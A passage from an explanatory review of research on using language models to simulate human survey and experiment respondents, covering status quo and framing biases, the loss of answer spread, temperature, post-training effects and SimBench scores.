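The college problem has the largest simulated effects in the table, but their meaning is somewhat uncertain because the printed results contradict each other.

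The second paper's table of choices shows that, after the complex chat, 50 of 70 people (71.4%) picked College A when they already worked there, and 28 of 49 (57.1%) picked it when they worked at College B. GPT-4.1's accuracy in the two groups was also 71.4% and 57.1%. Taken at face value, the match implies that the model answered College A for everyone, whatever their current job. It would then have shown no status quo bias, while people showed a bias of 14 percentage points.

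However, the human effect size printed in the second paper does not match these counts. Shares of 71% and 57% give an h of 0.30, but the paper prints 0.59. Comparing the 71% who stayed at College A with the 43% who stayed at College B gives 0.59, and the same comparison reproduces the printed human values for the budget problem and for the college problem after the simple chat. If the table's labels are right, this is the wrong calculation. If 60% of people prefer College A regardless of where they work now, 60% stay at A and 40% stay at B, which gives an h of 0.40 even though there is no status quo bias.

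Another explanation is possible. The second paper also reports how many of the people who chose each college the model identified, and there the labels for the College B group are reversed. With those labels, 57% of the group stayed at College B, and GPT-4.1 predicted that everyone in the group would. If they are correct, the share of people choosing College A fell from 71% to 43% when College B was the current job, a bias of 29 points, while the share GPT-4.1 predicted fell from 100% to 0%. The ordinary formula then gives the printed effect sizes.

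Two things favour this second explanation. First, the investment problem has the same conflict. If its table of choices is right, 80% of people chose the moderate-risk company after the complex chat when they already held it, and 21% did when they held the other one. That would be an enormous status quo effect, yet Pilli and Nallur report none. Swapping the labels in one group turns the 21% into 79%, which removes the effect and matches their text. Second, with the labels swapped, GPT-4.1 followed the prompt that asks for bias and predicted that nearly everyone would stay in their current college. With the labels as printed, it would have predicted that nearly everyone in College B would leave, despite being told to favour the status quo.

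GPT-4.1 most probably predicted that everyone would choose the status quo, exaggerating the bias as much as possible. This is still an inference from printed summaries, but Pilli and Nallur have released the individual choices, which should resolve the uncertainty about the labels.

The accuracy is 66% whether the model erases the status quo bias or inflates it to 100 points, so a reader who saw only the accuracy could not tell which had happened.

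The same labels also give the budget effects in percentage points, which don't always match Cohen's h. After the complex chat, 84% of people chose the 50-50 split when it was in place and 47% when it was not, a difference of 37 points. GPT-4.1's shares were 100% and 75%, a difference of 25 points. The model therefore understated the effect in points, even though its h was larger (0.89 against 0.79), because h gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100% and one of the model's shares was 100%. After the simple chat, the model overstated the effect on both measures, with a difference of 55 points against 35 for people. An evaluator who wants to know how many more people a default would sway should compare the shares directly.

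### A population check that only asks whether a bias is present

Pilli and Nallur measured individual accuracy and also checked whether the simulated sample as a whole showed the biases that people showed. For each problem and each kind of chat, they tested whether the effect was statistically significant in people and in the model, and they counted a match when both effects were significant or neither was.

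GPT-4.1 matched people in nine of the twelve framing comparisons (six problems, each with two kinds of chat), or 75%. In the other three, it showed a significant framing effect that people did not. The second paper uses a narrower score called precision, which is the share of the model's significant biases that people also showed. On the status quo problems, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 1.00 (4 out of 4), and the researchers write that the model reproduced the bias faithfully.

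Both college comparisons are among those four successes. The human effects in them were 0.46 and 0.58, while the model's were about 2.8, more than twice the 1.26 that Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in their original experiment. A model that reproduced the human shares exactly would have received the same score. Over all twelve comparisons, GPT-4.1's h differed from the human value by an average of 1.05, which is larger than any human effect in the study (the largest was 0.79).

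Significance also depends on how many people took part. With about 44 people in each group, as in most of the framing problems, h has to be above roughly 0.42 to be significant. Attribute framing after the simple chat had an h of 0.29, so it counted as "no bias". Yi Kuang, Yuan-Na Huang and Shu Li, who ran the experiment the problem comes from, found a slightly smaller effect of 0.27, but it was highly significant because their sample was much larger. If Pilli and Nallur had recruited several times as many people, some of their "false positives" would probably have become matches, even if neither the human effect nor the model's had changed.

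With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1-mini matched people by this measure in ten of the twelve comparisons, while GPT-5, although newer, matched them in only four. Little can be concluded from this difference because the measure ignores the sizes of the effects.

The findings on mental load need similar caution. Pilli and Nallur report that the complex chat significantly strengthened risky-choice and goal framing in people, and that GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern of changes when told to be biased. The GPT-4.1 result is a rank correlation of 0.77 across six problems, with a p-value of 0.07. The human result also looks weaker than reported, because the first paper's confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for samples of this size. For the budget problem after the simple chat, it gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.96, while the second paper gives 0.43 to 1.15 for the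 same participants. With intervals of the proper width, neither increase in framing would be significant, so there may be no reliable change for the models to reproduce.

### Telling the model to be biased

GPT-4.1's predictions on the status quo problems got worse under the bias-instructing prompt. The prompt asked for human weaknesses, to correct for a model that reasons more like a textbook than like a person. On the investment problem, people showed almost no bias, with an h of 0.08 after the simple chat and 0.04 after the complex one, but GPT-4.1's values were 2.77 and 2.76. Its effects on the budget problem rose to 2.78, more than three times the human effects. Across the twelve comparisons, it now predicted a significant bias in five of the six cases where people had none. On the status quo problems, its precision dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 and its individual accuracy from 67.5% to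 55.3%.

The instruction even changed answers to questions that offered no status quo. In the neutral version of the budget problem, after the simple chat, 14 of 60 people chose the 60-40 split. GPT-4.1, when told to be biased, predicted that choice for 56 of them. The instruction apparently led it to avoid the answer that looked sensible.

The prompt had a different effect on framing. For risky choice after the complex chat, it lowered the model's h from 2.45 to 0.81, close to the human 0.73. For goal framing, it lowered h from 1.98 to 0.74, compared with 0.57 in people. Asking for more bias therefore reduced the bias and improved the match with people in the two framing problems where the neutral prompt had exaggerated most, but it worsened the exaggeration in the attribute problem. Pilli and Nallur's match score falls from 75% to 58% under this prompt. It reflects hardly any of the improvement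 because a framing effect that shrinks from enormous to realistic counts as a match both before and after. Nobody could have known in advance which problems the instruction would help, and a researcher without human data could not find out afterward.

### Replacing people's words with random text

Pilli and Nallur also tested whether the predictions depended on the people at all. They replaced everything the participants had typed in the transcripts with randomly generated text, and left the chatbot's questions and the rest of the prompt alone. Accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the models rely on the structure of the conversation and on the choice problem, and that GPT-4.1 had learned what humans tend to do but not "what this human is likely to do".

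This fits the goal problem, where adding the transcript changed all 31 predictions of public transport to the car. The chatbot asked everyone in the group similar questions, so the questions themselves could push the whole group towards the same answer. Removing the demographics also made little difference to the population results. GPT-4.1 still matched people in nine of twelve comparisons with the neutral prompt.

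The test is limited by the participants' replies, which may have contained nothing that could predict a choice between two colleges. The replies were short, and the researchers had deliberately chosen topics unrelated to the choice problem, such as pop music or the number of bedrooms in a house. A model might make better use of richer material.

The goal problem offers faint and conflicting evidence that GPT-4.1 could predict individual choices. Among people who read the note after the complex chat, the reconstructed counts imply that it predicted the car for nine, and all nine chose it. If those nine predictions had been assigned to people at random, five or six would have been correct. But among people who had the simple chat and no note, it predicted public transport for five and was right about only one, slightly worse than chance.

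On the status quo problems, GPT-4.1's best accuracy over the 1,100 participants was 68.5%, reached with the prompt to answer naturally. Based on the printed counts, a rule that gives everyone in each group that group's most common answer would have been right about 767 people, or 69.7%. The rule uses no transcripts, but it has the advantage of being derived from the human answers.

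## How widespread is the distortion?

Pilli and Nallur's results come from six choice problems and one pool of participants. Other researchers have compared simulated answers with human ones in opinion polls, shopping, stock ordering, gambling and everyday advice. Almost all of them find that simulated people agree with each other more than real people do. Errors in the average answer vary more from study to study. Some simulations get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, some make people look more rational than they are, and a few match the human distribution closely.

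### Too little spread

For each question in four datasets, Ahn and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average, so the ratio is 1 when the two spreads are equal and 0 when every simulated person gives the same answer. In three of the datasets, the simulated answers had less spread than the human answers on between 84% and 95% of questions. The median ratios slightly understate the problem because they exclude questions on which the model gave every participant the same answer. There were 28 such questions in SocSci210, a dataset of social science experiments.

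The loss of variation can be much larger. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers with those that people in Singapore gave to moral questions in the World Values Survey. On the question about parents beating children, the standard deviation was 2.48 for the human answers and 0.48 for the simulated ones. The simulation did best on homosexuality, where it kept up to 70% of the human variation. A possible explanation in the paper is that homosexuality is the one moral question on which Singapore is openly divided, and that the models reflect this division.

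| Human data | Source | Simulated spread ÷ human spread |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, Singapore | *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* | 0.23–0.24 (average) |
| SocSci210 | Ahn and colleagues | 0.49 (median) |
| Twin-2K-500 | Ahn and colleagues | 0.58 (median) |
| Megastudy | Ahn and colleagues | 0.63 (median) |
| American National Election Studies | Ahn and colleagues | 0.99 (median) |

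A simulation can also nearly match the overall human spread while understating how much people disagree at any one time. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulates chief financial officers rating their optimism in 93 quarterly surveys. With all quarters pooled, the simulated standard deviation was 16.2 and the human one 17.6. Within a single quarter, the simulated spread was on average only 75% of the human spread. It was 26% for first-time respondents and 90% for those who had answered the survey before. The pooled figures are close because average optimism varied more from quarter to quarter in the simulation than in reality (a standard deviation of 9.5 against 6.7), which made up for most of the missing disagreement within quarters.

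Models' answers also vary too little when the models are given no persona. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. Ten people picked the better action in each dilemma. The researchers then put every dilemma to 25 models, 20 times each at temperature 1. Even where people split evenly, on average more than 91% of a model's answers recommended the same action. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, average agreement still never fell below 83%.

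Ten people can split five to five by chance even when the wider population leans one way, but this can't explain much of the gap. If 90% of people preferred one action, a group of ten would split evenly only about once in 700 dilemmas. A more serious limitation is that the models were advising a user, under instructions to commit to one action, rather than simulating people. An adviser has good reason to be consistent, and Taubenfeld and colleagues do not argue that an assistant should copy the population's split. For simulation, the result adds indirect evidence that sampling at temperature 1 restores little of the disagreement found among people.

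In shopping data, a constant answer can look accurate. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ten language models to repeat a 2010 experiment on Korean instant noodles. The original data are not public, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each of the experiment's 12 promotions offered a coupon, quantity discount, free gift or prize draw on one of three brands. Under each promotion, people said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand they would choose and how many units they would buy. The models answered the same questions using demographic profiles that reflected the original respondents. As a baseline, the researchers pooled the human answers across all 12 promotions and used that distribution as the prediction for each one.

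Four of the ten models predicted a purchase under every promotion. Their average error of 4.8 percentage points implies that about 95% of people said they would buy, so always predicting a purchase would be correct for about 95% of individuals. But it could not show which promotions sell more noodles. None of the ten models estimated the purchase rates as well as the pooled baseline, which ignores the promotions.

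The models did worse at predicting how many units people would buy. Moon and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real answers with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The pooled baseline was off by 0.64 units and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 1.47. Several models came reasonably close to the average quantity but did not reproduce how much people varied, including the unusually large purchases.

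The Pew Research Center found similar uniformity when it tested digital twins against high-quality polls in September 2026. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Both errors would follow if the models gave everyone in a group that group's typical answer. Pew's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), concludes that surveys of simulated respondents estimate the public mood poorly.

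### Right direction, wrong distribution

A simulation whose answers vary too little can still get the direction of change in the average answer right, which is what matters most in many experiments. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, examined this in nine experiments on how managers make decisions. Their human data came from a large project in which several research groups had rerun each experiment. In one experiment, participants decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. They tend to order less than the most profitable amount of a high-profit product and more than the most profitable amount of a low-profit one. In another, sellers set a minimum price at an auction and tend to set it higher when there are more bidders.

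The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several open models. The models reproduced most of the effects, often matching their statistical significance as well as their direction. But even the strongest models often produced a different distribution of answers from humans, and Zhang and colleagues identify a difference in spread as an important reason.

A short calculation shows how both results can hold. If two distributions have the same shape, the squared version of the Wasserstein distance splits into an error in the average and an error in the spread:

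$$W_2^2 = (\mu_s - \mu_h)^2 + (\sigma_s - \sigma_h)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for simulated and human answers. Suppose real managers order 50 units on average with a standard deviation of 20, while simulated managers order 52 with a standard deviation of 5. The averages contribute 4 to the squared distance and the spreads contribute 225, or 98% of the total. If the most profitable order is 75 units, both groups order too little on average, so the experiment "replicates". A supplier preparing for unusually large orders would still be misled. An order two standard deviations above the average is 90 units among the real managers and 62 among the simulated ones.

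*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a preregistered test, one whose hypotheses were set in advance. The simulated respondents' average answers put 22 candidate questions in roughly the same order as people's answers did, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. A survey designer who used such a simulation to drop questions that nearly everyone answers the same way would therefore drop too many.

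Simulated effects also tend to be larger than human ones. Cui, Li and Zhou found this in 2024 when they ran psychology experiments on language models. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, cites them for the related finding that the models appear to produce more falsely significant results than human subjects do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise describes the effects in earlier literature as going in the right direction but being too large.

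Too little spread in simulated answers can by itself inflate an effect and make it statistically significant when the human effect is not. Psychologists often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a treatment raises people's average answer by 0.2 points on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. The standardised effect is 0.2, which is not statistically significant with 100 people in each group. If the simulated average also rises by exactly 0.2 points, but the simulated answers have only 0.49 times the human spread (the median ratio in SocSci210), the standardised effect is 0.41. That is about twice the human effect and clearly significant with the same group sizes.

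Comparing raw differences avoids this problem, but the effects are sometimes still exaggerated. For example, GPT-4.1's effect in Pilli and Nallur's goal-framing problem was also much too large in percentage points.

### Too rational or too biased?

Some simulations shift answers towards the rational choice. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this with choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. The standard rational rule is to pick the gamble with the highest expected value, found by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. The share of people choosing a gamble correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would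 choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94. In a side test, GPT-4o's predictions of monkeys' choices were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

Step-by-step reasoning also made the predictions uniform. In a trial on 1,000 problems, repeated runs always gave the same answer even at temperature 0.7, so the researchers ran each problem once, and every predicted share was either 0% or 100%. For the open model Llama-3-70B, reasoning raised the correlation with human choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it also raised the average squared error in the predicted shares from 0.114 to 0.163. The model got better at predicting which gamble people prefer but worse at estimating how many prefer it. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would have chosen the setting with the less accurate distribution.

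An earlier paper, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), reports simulations of four classic studies. Larger models reproduced the human results better in three of them. In the fourth, where participants answer general-knowledge questions, larger models if anything did worse. Zhang and colleagues summarise this finding as larger models giving unnaturally accurate answers where real participants would often be wrong.

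A model that gives everyone the same answer can either understate or exaggerate a human bias, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Pilli and Nallur, who found models exaggerating human biases. Suppose 65% of people avoid risk by taking a sure payment over a gamble with a higher expected value. If a model works out the expected value and predicts the gamble for everyone, the simulated share taking the sure payment is 65 points too low. If it instead predicts the well-known human preference for the sure payment for everyone, the share is 35 points too high.

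Which answer the model picks may depend on the problem and the prompt. A list of payoffs and probabilities lends itself to calculation, especially when the prompt asks for reasoning. The tunnel accident and the two college jobs are textbook demonstrations of bias, and a model may have learned the usual answers. This explanation fits the evidence but remains a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models as well as different problems. Other evidence also suggests that models do not lean consistently one way. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 common human biases and found them in about half of the cases.

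### What newer models show

More recent models have less trouble predicting the average answer, at least when they are given good information. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. The participants read three Reddit comments and rated each view again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating, the comments, and a persona covering demographics and personality.

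For five of the six models, the average prediction did not differ significantly from the average human rating, but the distribution of predictions differed significantly from the human distribution for all six. Most models put too many people in the neutral middle and too few at the extremes. The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts. The shift here was therefore towards moderation rather than towards rational choice or an exaggerated bias.

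Small average errors also hid large individual ones. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference from the human ratings, about 0.01 points, because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. But its prediction for a given person was typically off by 0.82 points, the second-worst result of the six models. The averages were good only when the models were given people's initial ratings. When they had to generate those ratings themselves, all six failed to predict both the initial ratings and the later ones.

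One model may be more accurate than another without matching the distribution of human answers more closely. *Posterior Twins* (2026), which presents a simulation system for businesses, scores several leading models on 226 test cases. It reports how often each model's top answer was correct and how far the model's distribution of answers was from the human one.

| Model | Accuracy of top answer | Wasserstein distance |
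|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 3.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 4.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.9% | 2.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 4.19 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 but considerably further from the human distribution, while Claude Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor on both measures. The accuracy gap between the two GPT models is about three answers out of 226, so it could easily be chance. One of the paper's own models came closest to the human distribution, at a distance of 1.16, but was less accurate (70.5%) than all five models in the table. This favourable result needs independent confirmation because it comes from the company that made the model, but the ranking of the outside models is less open to that concern.

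Models with greater general ability are not reliably better at simulating people either. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports 30 tests of how well twelve models simulate people's security and privacy attitudes and behaviour. Newer models did only modestly better, and OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.3 points against 56.5 for its larger ones. The paper's explanation is that more capable models may be worse at imitating real users' shortcuts and poor decisions.

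### SimBench

The studies so far use different questions, models and measures, so their numbers are hard to compare. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 datasets into a common format. The datasets cover moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model receives a question and a description of a group, and predicts the share of the group that gave each answer.

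The score compares the model's error with that of a uniform baseline, which assumes that every answer is equally popular:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

TVD is the total variation distance, $P$ the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ the uniform baseline. A perfect prediction scores 100, a prediction no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero. The formula is undefined when people are evenly split, because the baseline's distance is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the baseline's average distance over the whole dataset, not its distance on the single question.

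This way of scoring removes the reward for always predicting the majority. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, the uniform baseline is 0.2 away from the truth, and a model that always predicts A is 0.3 away. Under the basic formula, that model scores −50, even though it is right about 70% of individuals. Always predicting the majority beats the baseline only when more than 75% of people choose the same option. At 90% it scores 75, because few people differ from the majority.

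The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so its predictions removed about 40% of the error of a baseline that assumes all answers are equally common. GPT-4.1 came third with 34.55. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means they did worse than the baseline. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher.

The scores also come from a favourable way of asking. With models trained to follow instructions, Hu and colleagues asked for the percentages directly, because the results matched people's answers much better than the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. A model that can produce accurate percentages for a group may still fail to reproduce them when it simulates the group's members one at a time.

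SimBench scores rose steadily with each multiplication of model size, but extra computation when answering did not help. Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size when they asked models for individual answers without personas. The largest Qwen3 model was much closer to the human distribution than a 14-billion-parameter version on party preference (a distance of 0.27 against 0.72), but further from it on the Luckin Coffee question (0.68 against 0.58). The two studies asked different questions in different ways, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

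### A gap that more simulated people cannot close

Adding more simulated people does not remove simulation bias. Wang and colleagues found a plateau at around 50 to 100 simulated people, even though they had given the models every profile detail in the data.

Suppose half of a population chooses A, but each simulated person chooses it with a probability of 0.6. With $n$ simulated people, the typical error in the share choosing A (the root mean square error) is

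$$\sqrt{(0.6-0.5)^2 + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}.$$

The first term is simulation bias, which does not depend on $n$, and the second is sampling noise, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The error is about 18 percentage points with 10 simulated people, 11 with 100, and 10.1 with 1,000. Adding more people beyond that barely reduces the error.

A random sample of 25 real people would also have a typical error of 10 points, so in this example a survey of 26 people is more reliable than a simulation of a million. If the simulation were off by only 2 points, it would be as accurate as a random sample of 625 people, and many researchers would be glad to get that accuracy without paying for a survey. A simulation's value depends on the size of its bias, which running it more times cannot reveal.

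The usual margin of error makes the problem worse because it covers only sampling noise. With 10,000 simulated people, the 95% confidence interval in the example would run from 59% to 61%, although the true value is 50%. Simulating more people would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Larger simulated samples do make comparisons between models more reliable. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of models was unstable with few simulated people and became much more consistent once the distances levelled off. A researcher who tests several models on a dozen personas each may pick the wrong one by chance.

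### Where simulations matched people

The clearest exception to the loss of spread is the American National Election Studies, with a median ratio of 0.99. But that median comes from only four questions, and on two of them the simulated answers had less spread than the human answers. The median of four values is midway between the second and third, so it can be close to 1 even if the ratios for individual questions are further from 1. Two groups can also have the same spread but give different answers. A group in which half answer 1 and half answer 3 has the same standard deviation as one in which half answer 3 and half answer 5.

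*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from the same survey. GPT-4 and several Llama models gave answers about abortion and immigration that were much more uniform within demographic subgroups than the real ones. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since one concerns the whole sample and the other its subgroups. As with the finance chiefs, too much difference between groups can offset too little difference within them.

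Brand choice in the noodle experiment is stronger evidence that models can match people, because the data were private and the models had to follow changes across 12 promotions. The best model, a Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, was off by an average of 5.5 percentage points per brand, compared with 18 points for the pooled baseline. Five of the ten models, not including GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, were closer to the human distributions than that baseline on the researchers' main measure.

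Moon and colleagues also scored a rule that predicts every shopper will choose the most popular brand under each promotion. Its predicted brand shares were off by an average of 24.2 percentage points, which implies that it would have predicted about 64% of individual choices correctly. Those shares were less accurate than assuming that all three brands sold equally well.

How closely the spread of simulated answers matches the human spread can also depend on how researchers obtain the answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares two methods on the Cooperative Election Study, a large US political survey. With one method, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average 0.042 above the human value. With the other, it was 0.423 below, mainly because the models often gave the same answer each time they were asked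 a question.

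## Why do models concentrate their answers, and can it be corrected?

Simulations lose some of the variation in human answers at the last step, when software turns the model's probabilities into a single answer. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely answer, so if the model gives every persona a 55% chance of choosing A, every persona chooses A, even if the true human share is 55%.

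This step, called decoding, explains only part of the problem. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also contributes, and published research findings in the training data may too.

### What temperature can and cannot do

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the model's odds for an option to the power $1/T$. The table shows how this changes the share of answers that go to A, the option the model favours.

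| Model's probability for A | T near 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| 95% | 100% | 99.7% | 81% | 64% |
| 99% | 100% | 99.99% | 91% | 71% |
| 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 86% |

Temperatures above 1 move the answers towards an even split, but they never move the favoured option below one half, because odds above 1 stay above 1 when raised to any positive power. If the model favours A and only 30% of people choose it, even a very high temperature leaves the simulated share 20 points too high.

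No single temperature suits every question either. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 99% on two questions, and 70% of people choose A on one and 95% on the other. Matching the human percentages requires a temperature of 5.4 on the first question and 1.6 on the second, and a researcher would need the human answers to calculate these temperatures.

High temperatures also make nonsense answers more likely because, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes, the probabilities cover the model's whole vocabulary, not just the survey's options. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens share a total probability of 0.1% evenly. At a temperature of 2, the software would pick one of them about 90% of the time. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes how to avoid this by restricting the model's output to tokens that belong to the answer options.

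Researchers can test how much concentration comes from decoding by examining the model's probabilities before an answer is sampled. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) examined these probabilities in three open models, using questions from the World Values Survey and telling each model to respond as a typical member of a given country. They measured spread with entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when every answer is equally likely. Entropy averaged 0.77 for the human distributions, while the models' averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.51. The answers were therefore too concentrated before decoding began, and sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce that concentration. The prompt may also contribute, since asking for a "typical" member invites the most common answer.

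Changing the temperature also does little for accuracy. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) reports tests in which models predicted people's incomes and how much money they would want in return for giving up various goods. Different temperatures and prompting strategies improved accuracy only marginally, while richer information about each person helped significantly.

### Training a model to be an assistant

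Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions or reasons through problems.

Pretraining uses a log score, which penalises overconfidence. If 70% of similar texts continue with A and 30% with B, the model's penalty is lowest when it gives A a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, instead rewards the model for the answers it produces. If A gets even slightly more reward than B, the expected reward is highest when the model gives A a probability of 100%.

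Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the standard version of that penalty, the best achievable odds of A against B are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the difference in rewards is twice $\beta$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. An option that started at 70% ends at 95%, and one that started at 40% ends at 83%. In the second case, post-training has turned the less likely option into the favourite, which no temperature setting can undo.

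The best evidence on what post-training does in practice comes from Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used these transcripts to compare base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models. The models predicted each response from the transcript up to that point. Each pair had the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

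Each prediction's score is its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better. If 70% of people choose A, a model that gives A a 70% probability scores 0.61 on average, and a model that gives it 99% scores 1.39. At temperature zero, both models would predict A for everyone and have the same accuracy.

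The post-trained models predicted people worse than the base models in almost every comparison. The average effect size, Cohen's $d$ (a difference measured in standard deviations), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved at predicting people.

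Overconfidence alone could produce this result, because the log score penalizes it heavily, but it would not lower accuracy, because each model's most probable answers would stay the same. Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on the experiments with discrete choices and found that the post-trained models did worse there too. Post-training must have changed which answers are most probable, as in the 40% example above. Fitting the best temperature for each post-trained model and measuring how much of the gap remains would separate the two effects.

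The losses were largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that people use rules of thumb on reasoning problems, and that a base model may learn these rules before training for correct answers overwrites them. That would fit the earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions about gambles too rational, although the Psych-201 comparison doesn't test the explanation directly.

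*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li et al., 2025) found that models gave overly uniform answers about abortion and immigration. It proposes an "accuracy-optimization hypothesis", that models give uniform answers because they prioritise the most common response. If post-training simply taught models to pick the most common human answer, they should have become more accurate on Psych-201, but their accuracy dropped. A version of the hypothesis could still be true if the training favours the answer that is most often correct or most welcome to users, which sometimes differs from the most common one.

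It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial models, because the companies behind the leading ones don't publish the base versions and outsiders cannot make the same comparison. Predicting the next response in a long experimental transcript also differs from answering a survey question as a persona, because the transcript shows the person's earlier choices.

### Copying published findings

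Psychology textbooks and papers repeatedly describe famous experiments, and usually emphasise what most participants did. A model that applied such a finding to every persona would predict the same response for all of them, and would exaggerate the bias that the experiment is known for.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) shows how readily models copy reported behaviour. The study concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which is usually measured by $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 2, losing a dollar matters twice as much as winning one, and when it is 1 the two matter equally. The researchers described an invented experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In some sessions the described participants avoided losses,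 and in others they sought gains. The models then made the same choices themselves.

GPT-4o's average $\lambda$ was about 1.24 when it was given text about loss-averse people, compared with 1.07 when the text was about gain seekers. For Qwen, the values were 1.74 and 0.93. Whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no significant difference.

The models' answers also followed the findings of real papers. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them the abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion, which report different values of $\lambda$. GPT-4o's own value was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after the abstract that reports 1.96, and 1.04 after the one that reports 1.07. Qwen's values moved in the same direction, but only from 1.05 to 1.17. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so these results partly reflect the models following instructions.

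Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The researchers told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits better, since 28 is more than 26. The models still favoured Tenits, though less strongly when this would cost them money.

All of these experiments put the findings in the prompt. Whether findings in the training data have the same effect remains untested. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the famous papers and one without. A cheaper test would compare famous problems with newly written problems of the same structure, using new human answers to both. Yechiam and Tarabeih also asked for the models' own choices rather than predictions about other people. In addition, an average $\lambda$ shows which way the answers lean but not how much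 they vary.

### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

Pilli and Nallur told a model to be biased, which helped on some problems and hurt on others. Collecting a whole distribution of answers from the model is more promising.

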